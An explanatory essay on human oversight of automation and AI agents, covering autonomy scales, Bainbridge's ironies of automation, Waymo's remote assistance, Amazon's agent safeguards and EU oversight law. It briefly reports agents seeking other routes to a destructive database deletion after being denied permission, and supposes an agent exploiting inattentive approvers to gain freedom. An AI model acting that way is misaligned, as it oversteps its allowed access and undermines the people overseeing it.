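It also matters who may change the level. If the clerk does it herself, she keeps her authority and always knows which setting is active, but she has to think about the settings when she has the least time. Many writers call a system "adaptable" if the user changes its level and "adaptive" if it changes its own. An adaptive system spares her the decision, but she may be wrong about what it is doing. If she believes the agent is waiting for her approval when it has begun to pay by itself, nobody is checking the payments. Sometimes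 a person has no time to agree to anything, and several researchers on car automation accept that the car may then take control without the driver's instruction.

As a compromise, the system can propose a change of level. The ten-level scale can describe this decision too. The agent could switch once the clerk approves, switch unless she vetoes within a minute, or switch and tell her. For a payments agent, approval seems right for a switch to more freedom, because unnecessary freedom could lose a payment. A simple notice may be enough for a switch to less, since an unnecessary check takes only a few minutes.

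If the agent takes over when 20 invoices are waiting and hands back at 19, control will switch back and forth all afternoon and the clerk will lose track. Setting the thresholds further apart, say at 20 and 8, prevents this. A predictable rule also helps fraudsters, who can send a false invoice on the last afternoon of the month if they know the agent pays without approval then. How well people adapt to switching also depends on the stage of the task. In laboratory work modelled on air traffic control, people adapted better to changes in the automation of gathering information or carrying out actions than to changes in the automation of analysis and decisions. The clerk would probably cope if the agent sometimes typed in the payments for her, but if it sometimes judged disputes with suppliers, she would come back to half-finished reasoning that she had not followed.

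### Autonomy levels for AI agents

Researchers have proposed new scales for AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role of the user. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. This is broader than ISO's definition, in which an autonomous system can change its own goal. Their example throughout is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

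At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the tasks. She might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis herself, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work and asks for her preferences and expertise. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to take control or edit its output directly.

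At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts her only when it cannot resolve something alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs her consent. At level 5 she is an observer. She can read a log of what the agent does, but she can control it only with an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

These roles only partly match the clerk's. She is an approver in the everyday sense when she releases every batch, whereas Feng and colleagues' approver resembles a stand-in. Both arrangements would be level 4, because an agent that needs consent for each of 479 payments a week contacts the user for the same kinds of reason as one that needs a password once a month. The level therefore doesn't show how much of her attention the agent will take, or even whether a person is involved, since the user may be another AI agent.

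The scale is more informative about control. A firm that buys a level 3 agent learns that its clerk may be unable to take over a half-processed invoice and finish it herself when she sees the agent going wrong. She would have to pause the agent, explain the problem and hope that it understands, even though she is more involved than she would be at level 4.

The paper's main claim for designers is that autonomy is separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent has the means to do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that asks its user often but has the bank password has less autonomy and more agency, and is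 probably a greater concern for an accounts department.

The designers therefore recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many small decisions in which errors do little harm. They leave some problems open. At level 4, users may lose interest and approve without thinking, and an agent with aims of its own could exploit this to gain more freedom. The agent must also reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, which is hard.

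Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice of level visible to others. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. A developer who later gave the agent a new tool would need to renew the certificate.

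The proposed test does not fit the definition very well. The agent first attempts tasks alone, and if it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a person gives it approvals, then advice, then more help, until it succeeds. This works for a capable agent designed to ask for input, because it will stall until somebody answers. But a poor agent that never asks for input or accepts help will fail every round, so the test gives it no level, even though it is highly autonomous by the definition. A certifying body would need to record how often an agent asks for input separately from how well it performs.

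*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about applying such a rule mechanically. An agent that can earn money by itself at level 5 poses similar risks to one that can do so at level 4 after one simple approval.

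Level names, like level numbers, can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, sets out Feng and colleagues' levels alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023). Level 2 of the earlier scale is "AI as a consultant", but at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant. A project manager who asks for "a consultant-level agent" could therefore get either an AI that gives advice when asked or one that runs the project and occasionally asks for her opinion.

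*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines a newer scale for teams of people and AI systems that write software. Its five levels, AL0 to AL4, are based on four dimensions of authority and run from human-centred methods to "AI-first orchestration". The paper also relates each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's list, so a reader can compare it with older systems. Authority is easier to check than a role, because a firm can look up whether an agent has permission to change code, but not whether the programmer is acting as a collaborator or has started to approve everything.

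Both scales have the same problem when they reduce a working relationship to one number. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* presents its four dimensions as complete and non-redundant. If none is redundant, an agent can be high on one and low on another. Even with only two settings per dimension, there are 16 combinations to fit into five levels. The levels fit only if the dimensions rise together, and in that case one dimension would have been enough. A profile of four separate values would avoid the problem, much as the four-stage model does, but it would be less simple.

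### Are levels the wrong unit?

All these scales rank systems from less automation to more, and some researchers think ranking them this way is a mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The board objected that the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the people who operate and supervise it.

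*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, offers an alternative that comes from work on robots. It begins with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part. The designer goes through the task step by step and records who can do each step, who could help, and what help would require. The person and the machine must each be able to see what the other is doing (observability), predict what it will do next (predictability) and influence what it does (directability).

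Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number, a common sign of fraud. The agent can spot the change at once, but only the clerk can phone the supplier and recognise the bookkeeper's voice. She needs the old account number and a phone number from before the change, because a fraudulent invoice will list the fraudster's phone number. The agent needs notice that the call is under way so that it doesn't pay in the meantime. A label such as "conditional automation" or "user as an approver" doesn't specify what information the clerk and the agent each need. A firm could choose the right level and still pay a fraudster if it gave the clerk only the phone number on the new invoice.

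People often lose control when a machine does more, but a single row also wrongly suggests that they always do. If the agent collects every changed account number on one screen, with the old number beside it, the clerk has more control than before, even though more of the work is automated. The row also makes the highest level look like the goal. A vendor whose product is at level 3 will usually advertise the next version as level 4, whether or not it is better for customers.

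Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, apply the objection to cars. They point out that every name on the SAE scale describes what the automation does. They compare the driver of a Level 2 car to someone who may have to finish a two-person assignment without notice, whose teammate has the only copy of the instructions, and who will get all the blame if it fails. Engineers create such arrangements through what Canellas and Haga call leftover allocation: they automate whatever the technology permits and assume that the human can do the rest, although nobody has checked whether the remaining tasks make sense together.

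They also complain that under the SAE standard, the manufacturer assigns a car's level based on design intent, and no one measures it. One car can have features at different levels, depending on conditions, so the driver must keep track of which level applies.

Thomas Sheridan, who proposed the ten levels, agreed with part of this. In a 2018 comment that Canellas and Haga quote, he said he had never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation", and he cited the categories for cars as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

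The evidence in *Unsafe At Any Level* is weaker than its conclusion. Canellas and Haga cite six fatal accidents, five of them in Teslas at Level 2. These accidents cannot show that the scale was to blame without data on how far the cars had driven, or a comparison with similar cars designed without reference to the levels. The SAE text also gives the driver a role at each level, even if the level names don't mention it, and states that it imposes no requirements. But the scale can still influence design. According to Canellas and Haga, Level 2 was then the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, which gave manufacturers a reason to design for Level 2 and leave the driver responsible.

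Sheridan's comment was part of a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had studied intermediate levels of automation with Endsley in the 1990s, wrote the paper that the others answered. His paper was partly critical of levels, though he is sometimes counted among their defenders. He accepted that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. He wanted broader models and research closer to the problems of real designers. In their reply, *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence and supported both proposals, but were more willing to give up levels altogether.

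Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, defended stages and levels more firmly. The strongest reason to keep them is that they allow predictions. Higher levels, and automation that reaches further from information towards action, add up to a higher degree of automation. Slides hosted by NASA compare a higher degree of automation to a taller tree, because it improves routine performance but causes greater problems when it fails. The slides add that the designer can reduce these problems with transparency, which means showing the person enough of how the automation works to support their situation awareness. A designer therefore has a testable prediction before she builds anything. If she moves the invoice agent from suggesting payments to making them, she should expect faster routine work but a worse outcome when the agent fails.

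An interdependence analysis doesn't provide such a general forecast. It describes one task in detail, and the designer has to repeat much of it when the task changes. A regulator would struggle to compare 50 products this way. But the analysis can explain why two firms with agents at the same level get different results. If both firms give the clerk an hour to veto each payment, the model of stages and levels predicts roughly the same performance. If only one firm's agent shows her the old account number, that firm will catch the fraudulent change more often. Its designer can identify this reason by asking what the clerk needs from the agent.

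## The sceptics' view: do not rely on people as monitors

Designers who set a level of automation for each stage still expect someone to notice when the system goes wrong. Sceptics think a safe system should not depend on that at any level. They build on a paper about industrial process plants by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can add to the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. Her argument about taking over has six steps:

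1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate.
2. The operator must then watch the system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People gain and keep these by running the process.
5. Automation ends that practice.
6. The operator therefore has a task that only someone already in control could do.

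The first two steps describe how engineers worked in Bainbridge's time, and she offers no figures for them. For the third, she cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new setting. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while beginners overshot the target and kept correcting. She also observes that operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

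The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least evidence in the paper. Bainbridge states that unused physical skills deteriorate but cites no study for it. For knowledge, she asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have ignored since. Both claims are plausible and testable, but a firm deciding how often its clerk should practise needs to know how fast skills fade.

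In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues against relying on people as monitors. Citing experiments from 1950, she writes that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, and she asks who will notice when the alarm breaks. She adds that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

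Her other objection to monitoring follows from logic alone. If a firm installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, then nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. A monitor can only judge whether they look acceptable. The clerk can still check one invoice against one order, but she can't repeat the agent's calculation in her head when it chooses payment dates for 500 invoices by comparing discounts, late fees and forecasts of the bank balance.

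Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of monitors would lack the experience of those working in 1983, who had once run the automated plants by hand. An accounts department faces the same problem when it hires a clerk who has never paid an invoice herself. People who monitor the most reliable systems may then need the most training, since they get the least practice. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persist.

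Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, and she wanted computers to support human decisions. But for failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

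### Google's test drivers

Some engineers went further and decided to skip the levels at which a person must watch or stand ready, Levels 2 and 3 on the car scale. The best-known example is Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo.

In the autumn of 2012, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the self-driving project lent its Lexus cars to Google employees from outside the team for their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged by hand and then switched on the self-driving feature. They had signed a promise to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them. They found their commutes less tiring, but one of them turned round at 65 mph to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone with.

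Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that the videos also showed people napping and putting on make-up. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A couple of days after the nap, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human driver. Dave's article dates the filmed tests to 2013 and gives a top speed of 56 mph, so the two accounts do not quite match. Two former Google engineers gave a more extreme account in Arkansas Online's *Robot cars can't count on people* (2017), saying that employees climbed out of an open window and kissed while the car was moving, but a company spokesman disputed this.

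The test had no comparison group, and neither Waymo's post nor Dave's article gives the number of volunteers or how often their attention lapsed. The company had another motive, which was to serve people who can't drive. Still, the volunteers had promised to pay attention and knew about the camera, so ordinary customers would probably have behaved no better.

Krafcik and Chris Urmson, who led the project before him, thought better technology would make the problem worse. Urmson told reporters that drivers would become less reliable as the technology improved, according to an article carried by Lincoln Daily News. Krafcik later said, in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, that people trust a driver-assistance system too much when it works well.

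However, a car can become safer even if its driver becomes less attentive. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 in 100, so one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of them. One now goes uncaught every 20,000 miles, which makes the improved car five times as dangerous. But if the driver had caught only nine in ten to begin with, one would have gone uncaught every 10,000 miles, and the same change would have halved the danger. The case for skipping the middle levels therefore depends on how attentive drivers are before and after the change, which Google's anecdotes cannot establish.

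### A safe stop without a driver

A Level 4 car does not rely on a person to take over when something fails, so it must bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. It has to detect that it has a fault or can no longer interpret the situation, keep enough equipment working to drive briefly, find a suitable place and stop there. It needs a person only after it has stopped, to get it moving again.

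Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described this principle to Senator Edward Markey during his investigation of the industry (Aurora, 2026). The company requires that a truck remain safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway, if its remote staff do not answer a request for help. Waymo wrote to the senator that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection.

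This is close to Bainbridge's own advice. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Shutdown gives people time, and she thought they could be impressive problem solvers when not rushed. Her counterexample was an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised because it cannot stop.

Software agents vary in the same way. An agent can safely leave a doubtful invoice unpaid overnight, but one that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some customers in both systems and others in neither. Its designer has to divide the job into steps that the agent can either finish or undo, so that it has somewhere safe to stop.

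A safe stop also has to work without human advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises this point about cars that pull over when they lose contact with their remote operators. A car that needs guidance to get out of danger will be stuck there if it loses contact.

### The same argument about AI agents

In 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, expressed the same scepticism about relying on people to approve the actions of AI agents. He expects reviewers who must approve or reject one action after another to start well, become adequate and soon do a poor job. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports these comments, which he made to the technology site The Register.

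Brandwine attributes this to normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, see no harm come of it and begin to treat it as normal. His example is an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, responds less carefully after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency. He supports his claim with this comparison and his own experience, not with measured approval rates.

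Amazon's alternative has two parts. The first is what Brandwine calls accountability from end to end. Each agent has its own identity, so logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee, and whoever deployed it is responsible if it causes an outage. This gives the employee a reason to think about the agent's powers beforehand, though it doesn't itself stop an outage.

The second part limits what an agent can do. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows these to suit the task. Brandwine says agents sometimes fixate on a harmful route to a goal, such as deleting and recreating a database when they should upgrade it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. He reports much better results when people explain that deletion would disrupt a live service and tell the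 agent to avoid that. He does not claim that any of these measures is foolproof.

Other companies have made related proposals that vary in how much they leave to people. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, describes AI agents that handle routine security work while people oversee them without approving each action. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to build their accumulated judgement into AI systems that improve with use, instead of adding a human check at every step. IBM calls for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". That phrase fits a firm that has an employee approve an AI system's actions mainly so that it can blame the employee if something goes wrong.

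All four companies sell AI products, and a customer who has to approve every action gets less out of an agent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for example, sells agents that recruit staff, write code and process claims, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Waymo sells rides without a driver. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for data, but it doesn't refute Brandwine's argument, particularly as he also stresses the risks of agents.

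Amazon itself still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes incidents that internal documents linked to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nevertheless added reviews of AI-assisted changes by senior engineers. This fits Brandwine's argument if those engineers see few enough changes to study each one, but if they have to approve dozens a day, they are in the same position as the nurse he describes.

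### People move to other jobs

The main reply to the sceptics is that people are still involved after a company removes the driver or approver. They answer the machine's queries, handle its exceptions and deal with accidents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote assistants give advice the car may use or reject, and that none of them continuously watches a vehicle. On 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 per hour of an assistant's work.

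These figures show that Waymo no longer needs one person per car, but not how often a car needs help. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers, and that answers take seconds on average. It did not say how many requests the cars make, and the senator's office said that none of the seven companies he asked would disclose how often remote staff step in.

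A smaller team in the United States handles the harder cases, including collisions, contact with the police and towing. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, an assistant in Michigan phoned the emergency services after a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the kerb. The pupil had minor injuries.

Sceptics can accept most of this, because an assistant who answers questions doesn't have to watch for hours. But like any stand-in, the assistant joins each case partway through and mostly sees the unclear ones. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent an assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active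 signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause. The car had already stopped when it sent the question, which gave the assistant time but did not ensure a correct answer.

Another weakness is that a company that staffs its control room for an ordinary day will be short of people when one event confuses many cars. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed this problem. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on one Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon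 University, called this an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulation of how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### When the safeguard fails too

Machines that replace a human monitor can also fail. During the power cut, some stopped robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Stopping can be safe for one car but cause gridlock when dozens do it on the same streets. The commentary suggests the company might have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

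A safeguard is particularly weak if it fails for the same reason as the system it guards. Suppose the invoice agent makes one mistake in 1,000 payments, and the firm adds a second AI agent that misses one mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, one wrong payment in 10,000 goes undetected. But if both agents use the same model, and half of the first agent's mistakes come from invoice layouts that the model misreads, the second agent misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. About one wrong payment in 1,800 then goes undetected. If the firm tested the second agent only on other kinds of mistake, it would underestimate the number of undetected wrong payments more than fivefold.

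The school bus case had a similar weakness. Companies assure the public that their cars will reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on this. A car can reject advice only if it can recognise that the advice is wrong, and this car had requested help recognising the signals.

Amazon's safeguards have different weaknesses. Telling an agent why it must not delete a database depends on the agent's understanding, which may be what fails. A fixed rule in the database software that blocks deletion works even if the agent has misunderstood everything, but it stops only the actions someone thought to block. A human reviewer can catch problems that get past both, as long as she doesn't simply follow the agent's advice.

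Companies can also become complacent about their safeguards. A passage on the programmer Willison's blog (2025) applies normalisation of deviance to organisations that skip human oversight because nothing has gone wrong yet. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Brandwine uses the same idea to explain why reviewers become careless, but it applies equally to a firm that dismisses its reviewers after a year without incidents.

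Bainbridge's question about the broken alarm remains, because a checking program sends no warnings both when it has crashed and when it has found nothing wrong. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. The firm can follow this advice by having the bank software release a payment only after the second agent has approved it. A crash would then stop payments and prompt calls from suppliers, but wrong approvals would still go unnoticed until the money was missing.

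## The legal view: a person must be able to oversee and stop the system

European law requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems and stop them, whereas sceptics want systems that stay safe without a human monitor. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this requirement to high-risk systems, meaning those whose uses can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A system that assesses whether a person will repay a loan is high-risk, but an agent that pays suppliers' invoices is unlikely to be.

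### The case for a legal duty

Suppose a bank's system scores each loan applicant, and a loan officer sees the score before she decides. One applicant scores badly because he missed three payments last year. He missed them because another bank had closed his account by mistake, and he has a letter to prove it. The system has nowhere to enter the letter, but the officer can read it and approve the loan.

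An applicant's right to contest a decision depends on having someone like the officer to review it. If the appeal went back to the same system with the same data, the system would produce the same score. The officer can also explain her reasons to the applicant or a court, and her employer can correct or dismiss her if those reasons are bad.

People may also notice errors that testing did not reveal. Suppose a local hospital starts paying wages weekly instead of monthly, and the system treats each weekly payment as a month's income. The bank would not have found this error by testing the system on past applications, but an officer who sees poor scores for six nurses in one morning may suspect that something is wrong.

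Under the AI Act, human oversight is meant to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so the overseer doesn't have to catch everything. Even if she catches only a quarter of the remaining wrong refusals, applicants are better off overall, as long as she introduces fewer errors than she corrects and the bank doesn't test the system less carefully because she is there.

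A bank might not voluntarily pay an officer to oversee the system, because removing her saves her wages while applicants bear much of the harm from a wrong refusal. A legal duty also stops cheaper banks without officers from taking business from banks that keep them.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the Act mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, then lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers.

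The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The loan officer would need to know, for example, that the system is less reliable for self-employed people because its developers had little data on them. She would also need figures for the whole bank, since six unusual scores may never reach the same officer.

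The system must enable the officer to remain aware of automation bias, but she can understand the bias and still follow the score at the end of a long day. A provider might meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, although hiding the score until she has recorded her own view would probably do more to counter the bias.

The loan officer must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean that an applicant has a 62 per cent chance of repaying, or that he ranks above 62 per cent of applicants. At a bank where 95 per cent of borrowers repay, the first would make him a very poor risk and the second a fairly good one. An explanation on the screen helps only if the officer knows enough statistics to follow it.

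She must also be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The bank's procedures may discourage this even if the software allows it. If agreeing with the score takes one click and overriding it takes a form and a manager's signature, a busy officer will override it less often than she should.

Finally, she must be able to intervene or stop the system, using a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. For the bank, a safe state should mean that open applications wait for a person, since refusing them all would harm the people the duty protects.

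The article requires the provider to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require overseers to succeed, or set a share of errors they should catch. The word "effectively" in its first paragraph could support a stricter reading, under which a system fails the requirement if trained people regularly miss its errors. Courts will have to decide how strictly to interpret that word.

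A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### What the bank has to do

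The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must follow the provider's instructions for using the system and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell its employees before it uses such a system at work, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

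Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how a system operates. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent people to oversee the system.

Neither article specifies how much time an overseer needs for each case, how many cases she may handle in a day or how many systems she may watch at once. The only rule about numbers is the two-person rule for biometric matches, and it doesn't limit how many matches those two people check. With the same competence, training and formal authority, the officer has eight minutes for each application if she decides 60 in an eight-hour day, but two minutes if the bank gives her 240.

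A lawyer could argue that two minutes is not "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace. The bank could reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom covers only how the bank carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so if the provider's instructions set a limit of 60 applications a day, the bank would have to respect it. That limit would, however, make the provider's product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

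The Commission could settle some of this in guidelines. Since an amendment in 2026, its guidelines on the Act must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. The Commission could use them to specify what counts as enough time, without changing the law.

### When the duties apply

As of October 2026, neither article binds the bank yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the EU product-safety laws in Annex I.

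A system already in use before the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank installs its scoring system in November 2027 and does not change the design, these duties may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that affects overseers. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. People assigned to oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary training.

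### When is a human decision only a formality?

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the bank. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In these cases, people must still have safeguards such as human intervention, according to a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

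The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little. If a human decides, Article 22 doesn't apply, so a bank might hire someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. Regulators have tried to prevent this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". It also quotes the UK regulator, which calls decisions "rubber-stamped" when people approve them without real review.

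The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes it to banks. The Court had to decide whether calculating this score was itself an automated decision, even though the bank granted or refused the loan.

The Court relied on the German court's finding that, in practice, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. It concluded that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

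The Court also warned, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that companies could circumvent Article 22, leaving a gap in protection, if the score counted only as preparation. An applicant who wanted to know why he had scored badly could ask the bank, but it might have only the number. SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the number, but could reply that it hadn't decided anything.

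The ruling leaves open how much reliance on an automated score brings it under Article 22. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by London barristers, interprets the ruling as covering any automated information that significantly influences a decision. This seems broader than the Court's phrase "draws strongly", since a score can influence an officer without her drawing strongly on it. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, calls the practical meaning of that phrase an open question and maintains that relevant human intervention still takes a case outside Article 22.

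Outcome figures cannot fully answer this question. Suppose the bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. The officers may have followed the score without thinking, or they may have studied every file and found that the score was nearly always right. To tell which happened, the bank would have to find out what its officers do when a score is wrong.

### Green's objection

Green's main concern is that lawmakers assume people can do this checking. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the algorithms' operators. In comments to the Financial Times, summarised by the Ford School (2025),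 he said that overseers often have many cases and little time.

Suppose a benefits office will accept a system that wrongly refuses at most 10 claims in 1,000, and a vendor offers one that wrongly refuses 40. The office buys it only because the vendor promises that caseworkers will review every refusal. If they catch nine in ten of the wrong refusals, four remain. If they are so busy that they catch only one in four, 30 people lose money they are entitled to. The promise of review has then made those people worse off, because the office would have rejected the system without it.

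A survey of policies can show what their drafters assumed, but not how often the promise of oversight persuades an office to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. An office that badly wants to save money might have bought the system anyway, and removing the caseworkers would then leave 40 wrong refusals instead of 30. So Green's second flaw is most serious when an office adopts the system because of that promise.

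Lawmakers still rely on the promise that a person will oversee the system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds this promise in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in state bills that require human review. Spatola doubts that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

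### The moral crumple zone

If oversight fails, the overseer may get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human operator responsible for a system she had limited control over. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

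Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover how the pilot and the software work together during that time. If the software meets its specification and the plane still crashes, the failure can be attributed only to the pilot.

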